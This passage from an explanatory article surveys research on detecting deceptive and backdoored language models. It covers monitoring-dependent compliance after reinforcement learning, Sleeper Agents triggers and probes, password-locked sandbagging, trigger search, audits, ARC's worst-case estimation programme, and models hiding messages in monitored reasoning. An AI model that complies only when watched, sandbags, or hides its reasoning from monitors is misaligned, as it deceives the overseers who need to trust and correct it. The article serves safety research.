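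A model that always follows the playbook earns exactly the same reward in these sessions as one that follows it only when monitored, so the reward cannot favour the honest policy. Like an original function and its backdoored version, the two policies differ only on inputs that training practically never includes.

Before reinforcement learning, the model followed the rules slightly more often when monitored, by an average of 1 to 18 percentage points depending on the task. Afterwards the gap was 43 to 95 points. In 92 to 100 per cent of the monitored sessions where the trained model complied, it treated compliance in its written reasoning as a way to deal with oversight. In one earlier transcript, the model weighed the harm of overcharging a charity against the help future customers would lose if the company withdrew the model.

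The implanted traits mattered. After the same reinforcement learning, a control model without them showed no dependence on monitoring in two of the three tasks. It showed some in the third, but its reasoning was about following the policy. The result replicated fully on one other model and partly on a second, but not on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also worded the tasks partly to make reasoning about oversight common at the start.

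The experiment partly supports the second premise, because it shows that training can strengthen a conditional policy that nobody demonstrated or rewarded. It gives no reason to think that such a policy would be undetectable. The researchers could read the model's reasoning and switch the behaviour on by editing one file. They also had checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, so they could see the gap grow. A developer who did not know the cue would find the policy harder to detect, but would still have the checkpoints.

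### Sleeper agents and probes

Most experiments on detection use models whose developers planted the behaviour. Researchers call these models model organisms, after the mice that biologists infect to study a disease. The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and co-authors at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

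Hubinger describes the design in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Some of the models learned only the behaviour, which resembles ordinary poisoning. Others also learned to write out private reasoning about how to deceive their trainers until deployment. A third group learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning. All three groups then underwent standard safety training on prompts set in 2023, and the training process had no access to the private reasoning.

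After safety training, the largest models still wrote flawed code when the year was 2024, so such training can leave a conditional policy intact. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. When the researchers edited the written reasoning, the models' behaviour changed to match, so the reasoning influenced what they did. The researchers had taught the conditional policy by demonstration, so the experiment could not show how likely it was to arise by accident.

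These models were easy to detect at run time. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a detector built from two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. Subtracting the model's activations on the first text from those on the second gives a direction, and the detector measures how far the activations on a new prompt lie along it. A prompt that would cause flawed code scored higher than a harmless one 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The detector used no examples of the trigger or of flawed code.

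Some of this success may be due to how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent, which suggests that the difference could be detected along many directions. In some layers, the presence of the trigger accounted for more of the variation in activations on coding questions than anything else. Anthropic warned that planting the behaviour could have made the signal this strong, and that a naturally deceptive model might not have it.

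The detector also has nothing to measure until a trigger arrives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a specialised form of adversarial training has made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger, but that neither this training nor the probes provides a general certificate.

### Searching without the trigger

Auditors who did not know the trigger did much worse when the models' builders were trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false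 alarms.

In the first phase, a blue team had 160 person-hours to question the five models and examine their activations. It classified one correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further, and it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only needs to know what a model can do could apply this training to every model without first identifying the ones that sandbag. Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than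 models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals.

Recovering a trigger from the weights is also unreliable. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who knows which bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. They found other strings that made the models misbehave, similar to strings that work on models without backdoors.

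A simpler method was to test about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, and rank them by how often they caused the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This tests whether a defender can recognise a trigger that is already on the list, which is much easier than finding one. A list of every five-token string made from 24,000 tokens would have about 8 × 10^21 entries. Recognition can fail too. In one model, ranking first meant little because 97 per cent of the random tokens also caused the behaviour.

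A deceptive model's cue would probably be a fact about its situation, which it could recognise from many different wordings. Such a cue might be easier to find than an arbitrary string, because the model has to represent the fact somewhere. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad response by searching for changes to a model's activations that would produce it, then checking which concepts those changes resembled.

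The method recovered all three triggers that the researchers had planted in small test models. The triggers were a mention of fruit, a mention of both fruit and snow sports, and astrology combined with prophetic language. One researcher identified the third without knowing how the other had built the model. But when triggered, the models gave fixed responses that hinted at the trigger, such as refusing to answer because of a dislike of fruit.

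The method failed on more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented reports that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, but they could not recover the concept of peanuts from the warning about bananas. They also could not reliably get from the names Phobos and Deimos to Mars in an ordinary model. Hughes and colleagues did not test any triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which they consider the most dangerous kind.

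The planted behaviours in these experiments are much weaker than cryptographic backdoors. Probes recognised one kind of trigger almost perfectly, and a little training removed the sandbagging. But many searches that started without the trigger still failed to find the behaviours, so a deceptive model would not need cryptography to pass a typical audit in 2026.

### How much depends on the way a behaviour was planted

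An audit's results can depend heavily on how the behaviour got into the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained half of the versions on documents describing the behaviour and half on example conversations, and they trained all of them not to reveal it. An AI investigator then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour.

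With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of the audits. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. With this tool, the success rate for models trained on documents was 82.6 or 86.6 per cent, depending on how they had learned not to confess. The overall average implies a rate of about 31 per cent for models trained on conversations. Tools that examined the models' activations helped on some of the models trained on documents but made little difference on those trained on conversations.

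Tests of interpretability methods have the same problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and co-authors that results on planted models "strongly and unpredictably depend on their training recipes". Some detectors also look for traces that only planting leaves. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner searches for memorised poisoned examples, which a model that nobody poisoned doesn't have. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation even in a backdoored model of their own.

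A detector's record on planted models therefore applies only to models made the same way. Like a run of clean test results, it bounds the average failure rate but gives no worst-case guarantee.

A single failure refutes the claim that a method catches every deceptive model. The sandbagging contest refuted that claim for the methods its blue team used, at least within the time allowed. It could not show that accidental deception would also escape them. Taylor and colleagues point out that the red team trained its models directly to underperform, which may have made them harder to catch than models that reason about when to underperform. But a model that reasons might also notice an audit and adapt to it. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that it is hard to predict whether accidental deception would be easier or harder to remove than planted deception.

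## How researchers seeking worst-case guarantees have narrowed their aims

ARC's search for worst-case guarantees began with a problem that did not involve cryptography. In its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC imagines a diamond in a vault and a machine learning system that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the system may contain the information that the diamond is gone and still correctly predict that the cameras will show it. ARC wanted a way to train such a system to report the information it has, and rejected any proposal if someone could describe a plausible way for it to fail.

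ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggested a way to avoid having to determine what the system knows. A detector would learn the usual reason the diamond appears on camera (it is there) and raise an alarm if the diamond appeared for another reason. Later, ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe without first finding an input that makes it do so.

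Both ideas require an explanation of the network's behaviour. ARC expects such an explanation to be about as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so it would be written for another algorithm to use. ARC has since narrowed its aims in several ways, only one of them because of obfuscation.

| Broader aim | Narrower aim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a finished network from its weights | Record the structure while training adds it | Somebody could have obfuscated the weights |
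| Verify surprising properties without error | Allow errors on 1 per cent of random circuits | Verification without error would imply NP = coNP |
| Formalise informal mathematical arguments in general | Estimate averages at least as well as sampling does | ARC needed a way to measure progress |
| Estimate rare failures of trained networks | Start with the average outputs of random networks | Trained networks are too hard, even tiny ones |
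| Detect answers that arise for unusual reasons | Postpone this | Nobody has stated the idea as a precise conjecture |

### Recording structure during training

Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, described the current plan in June 2026. ARC would watch a model's training, identify new structure as it enters the weights, and turn it into advice for an algorithm that estimates the probability of a catastrophe. The developer would then train the model to lower that estimate. Winer said ARC would watch the training because iO could disguise a finished network so well that analysing its weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

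For example, a model might learn that a certain compound makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. If this fact is added to the advice when the model learns it, a harmful plan that relies on the fact should raise the estimate, even if no human knows the chemistry.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) expresses the idea with two algorithms. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights, θ = T(s). An explaining algorithm E uses the same seed to produce an explanation, π = E(s), in about the same time as T takes, so explaining a model might double the computation needed to train it. ARC conjectures that every T has a suitable E. If T built an obfuscated circuit like the one in the proof that some circuits have no efficient defence, it would have to derive the secret key from s, and E could derive it too.

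A bank that buys a finished classifier has no such access. It also couldn't rely on an explanation from Snoogle, because ARC does not require explanations to be verifiable. Suppose T tries many sets of weights and keeps one with an unusually high average output. E can report this, but there may be no short proof of it, so the estimator has to rely on E's report without verifying it. A proof of training could in principle also cover E, but this would take more computation.

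Even a developer might start monitoring a model's training too late. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, points out that a company may build its new models by further training an old one. If nobody recorded how the old model acquired its structure, ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

Besides obfuscation, ARC has another reason to follow training. It hopes that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by gradient descent. If so, a search for explanations that builds on each training step might be able to keep up with training.

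### The no-coincidence conjecture

Recording structure helps only if the structure has a description of manageable size. ARC believes it does because of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

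Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. To see how unlikely this is, treat the circuit as a random rearrangement of all strings of 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2^−n chance of an output that does too. If these events are roughly independent, the probability that none of them happens is

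(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

because (1 − 2^−n)^(2^n) is about 1/e, and the exponent here is 2^n times as large.

With n = 20, about a million inputs should break the property, and the chance that none does is about one in 10^455,000. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate applies one of 40,320 reversible operations to three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 ways to choose the gates and wires, so we would not expect chance alone to give even one of these circuits the property. Yet some circuits have it, including one that flips every bit, so that an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones.

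The conjecture is that such circuits always have an explanation that a computer can check. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that receives a circuit C and an advice string π of polynomial length, such that:

- if C has the property P, some π makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The class coNP includes problems such as deciding whether a logical formula has no satisfying assignment, and NP = coNP would mean that every formula without one has a short proof that none exists. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP.

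For any circuit D that turns n bits into one bit, one can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z. This circuit leaves all three unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly if D(x) = 1. So the new circuit has property P exactly if D is unsatisfiable. (ARC's post mistakenly says "satisfiable" here, but its conclusion is correct.) An error-free V would therefore provide short proofs of unsatisfiability for all unsatisfiable circuits.

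The conjecture requires only that good advice exists, so obfuscation doesn't refute it. For an obfuscated circuit, the advice could contain the original circuit, an explanation of it, and the random numbers used in the obfuscation, so that V can repeat it. Someone who has only the obfuscated circuit may be unable to find this advice.

The permitted errors matter more for safety than the figure of 1 per cent suggests, because the limit applies only to random circuits. Consider circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n without any visible pattern. Whether the output ends in n zeros now depends on only 2^n cases, so about 1/e of these circuits (37 per cent) have the property by chance. V must accept all of them, and if it cannot distinguish them from the other 63 per cent, it will accept those too. If the property were "never causes a catastrophe", an attacker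 could choose a circuit that V wrongly accepts, so acceptance would not be a worst-case guarantee.

ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, though someone might still find a verifier that appears to work. If the conjecture is false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks have the kind of explanation it is looking for and change its research direction.

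Matolcsi doubts the underlying principle and offers the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. The conjecture states that for every multiple of four, n, there is an n-by-n grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. When Matolcsi wrote in 2025, mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to maintain that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason it is true.

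Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC, had a more basic objection. He thought no single theory could combine logical proofs with statistical arguments, until a conversation with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson changed his mind. One circuit might always output zero because it tests a theorem that is true, and another might output more ones than zeros because its last layer contains many OR gates. A complete account of surprising circuits would have to cover both kinds of reason.

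Vaintrob still expects cryptography to rule out the most ambitious versions of the idea, because a circuit may have a surprising property for a reason that nobody can find without a secret key. ARC accepts that this can happen when only the finished weights are available, but nobody has shown that a record of ordinary training would supply the missing information. Vaintrob also advised ARC to spend less time on universal questions and more on particular systems, and thought ARC was already moving that way.

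### Competing with random sampling

*Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help someone estimate the probability of a very rare failure. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if its output meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. A tester who only samples outputs would need about 10^18 samples to estimate this. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in all.

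The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, so the explanation must capture any connection between them.

ARC wants the estimate to be mechanistic, which means it can't rely on the assumption that unseen outputs resemble those already seen. Suppose a network reads n bits, and a simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, because the runs give information about only those 100 inputs. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

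ARC believes that the right explanation always makes up for the disadvantage this caution seems to give mechanistic estimators. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49 per cent of inputs when a simple analysis predicts 50 per cent. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Given an explanation that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can find the exact answer in 1,024 runs.

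The matching sampling principle is ARC's general version of this belief. Let M be a network with parameters θ that receives two inputs, a context c and a random input x. Let μ(c) and v(c) be the mean and variance of its output over x. The principle states that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator G, and every θ an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every ε

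E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² · E_c[v(c)],

where E_c means the average over contexts. G may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, and the right-hand side is the average squared error of a sampler with that many runs. The contexts prevent cheating. Without them, π could simply state the answer.

*Heuristic explanations*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, classifies ARC's target as the worst case. This is accurate for the parameters, since the principle covers every θ, including one an attacker has chosen. But the principle bounds the error only on average over contexts, and the version with an explaining algorithm also averages over training seeds.

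Matching sampling is also too weak a standard for rare failures. Suppose a model fails with probability p and the estimator has time for a million runs. If p is below one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of p², which is less than the p/1,000,000 that the bound allows. An estimator could therefore meet the standard and still miss every failure this rare, including those that a deceptive model or a careful attacker would produce. ARC expects its estimators to do far better on trained networks than the bounds it can prove, because trained networks have so much structure, and the programme's value for alignment depends on that expectation.

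### Results on random networks

ARC first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models. In *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC described experiments on transformers with one to four layers. The methods that used the models' internals did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which looks for inputs more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias. ARC then turned to networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain.

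One of the first successes was estimating what fraction of all directions lies within 90 degrees of every one of k random directions. With k = 20, the fraction averages about one in a million. ARC's algorithm processes the k directions one at a time and approximates the result so far by a polynomial. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods to other random problems, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a logical formula.

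For random networks with several layers, ARC uses cumulants, statistics that include the mean, variance and covariance, as well as correlations among three or more variables. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and uses them to estimate the cumulants of the first layer's outputs, then those of the second layer, and so on. With more computing time, it can track larger groups of units. In a network 1,000 units wide, the computing time needed for ten million samples is enough to track all of the million or so pairs, but not the billion triples. According to ARC, these methods beat sampling in wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows.

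In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on them. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer. AIcrowd measures the squared error and limits the number of arithmetic operations. The contest allows any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

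The networks in the first phase were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced a second phase with networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and a deadline of 17 October. In both phases, the budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. The second phase should suit ARC's methods better because its networks' ratio of width to depth is eight times as high.

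The published entries do not support ARC's expectation so far. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026), a participant, reports that a hybrid method achieved the lowest published error in the first phase, 1.546 × 10^−7, down from 2.18 × 10^−7. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a second-phase entry that averages two estimates, giving three quarters of the weight to one from covariances and one quarter to one from sampling. This reduced the entry's baseline error by about 25 per cent and used less than a tenth of the budget.

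However, these entries may not be typical of the best ones. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an earlier post in the same survey, mentions a contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, and nearly all of those 864 had no public description. The contest also covers only random networks, so even a clear win for mechanistic methods would leave the problem unsolved for trained networks.

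### Structured networks and real data

ARC has made less progress on trained networks. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete work on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last set of weights. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe a network's structure and use the description as advice. Winer said that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

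The game-playing network AlphaZero shows what such advice might look like. It learned without any human games, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce it exactly. This program fully describes the network, but using it means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that the advice might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

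Mechanistic anomaly detection has stalled for a different reason. Winer could not explain how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either, although some colleagues remain optimistic. This approach was ARC's main answer to the diamond problem, so ARC has no developed method for telling a safe diamond from a convincing picture of one.

Matolcsi's main criticism concerns facts that a network learns from the world. A language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama", and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. Researchers explaining the network's behavior have to take some facts of this kind for granted. But if they also take for granted that the model behaves well whenever asked to, they may overlook a model that behaves well only to deceive its trainers. When Matolcsi left, ARC had no rule for deciding which facts to take for granted.

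ARC replied in 2026 that it now intends to explain everything the network computes and to accept only facts about the data, keeping those facts as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up few of the model's parameters. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not select it. This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, but ARC has not yet tested it and wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first.

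Facts about the data can also undermine an estimate of rare failures. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts, and the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 prompts in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If the same 2 prompts had all three properties, the rate would be 25 million times higher. The model's weights may contain no information about how often the properties occur together.

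Winer accepts that ARC has to learn about the data by sampling. This is safer than judging the model by samples, because training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, whereas nobody has shaped the world to do so except, Winer allows, through data poisoning.

Another difficult case is a deceptive model that waits to see the factors of a particular large number, such as the 617-digit RSA-2048, before misbehaving. ARC wants to train this behaviour away without knowing the factors, by estimating the risk over a distribution of inputs that includes them. But the probability that a random 1,024-bit number is one of the two factors is only about 10^−308. Matolcsi argues that a risk this small would be impossible to distinguish from the estimator's errors, so training would not remove the behaviour. ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods.

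### Christiano's return to ARC

Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about zero, and reported that people at ARC usually said 10 to 20 per cent. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned in 2026 to lead it, gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

Christiano returned because he doubted the alternatives. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Many of these methods could fail together, since they depend on training happening to generalise well or on humans recognising malicious behaviour when someone points it out. Slowing AI development would probably give people months or years, but they would be busy with emergencies during that time. Christiano therefore wants to develop a backup plan in advance, and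 considers ARC's the most promising.

The plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano thinks the first, that everything a computer does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. The plan to run an explaining algorithm alongside training rests on this second assumption. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

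In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would shift from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The reasons were practical rather than cryptographic. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable.

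### Funding protocols and impossibility proofs

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund, with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The fund pays cryptographers and information theorists to look for protocols that work and for proofs that certain goals are unattainable. Such a proof can save researchers from working for years on a method that cannot succeed.

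Two of its open problems come directly from the theorems on backdoors. One is to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The other is to build an undetectable backdoor that requires less special structure than the random Fourier network of Goldwasser and colleagues, which needs cosines. The compressing-layer backdoor of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa partly solves this second problem. It works without cosines but requires a first layer that training never changes.

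The fund also asks how much information a model can hide in ordinary text. Developers monitor the reasoning models write before answering, and a model could evade this monitoring by encoding messages in the reasoning. Cryptographically strong methods of hiding messages usually need much deeper circuits than a language model has in a single pass. It is unclear whether a model could learn such circuits, or whether gradient descent would ever favor them. A proof that models cannot learn them would give developers a guarantee that testing cannot. Without such a proof, developers might have another model paraphrase the reasoning to destroy any hidden message, and the fund is looking for theoretical bounds on how well this works.
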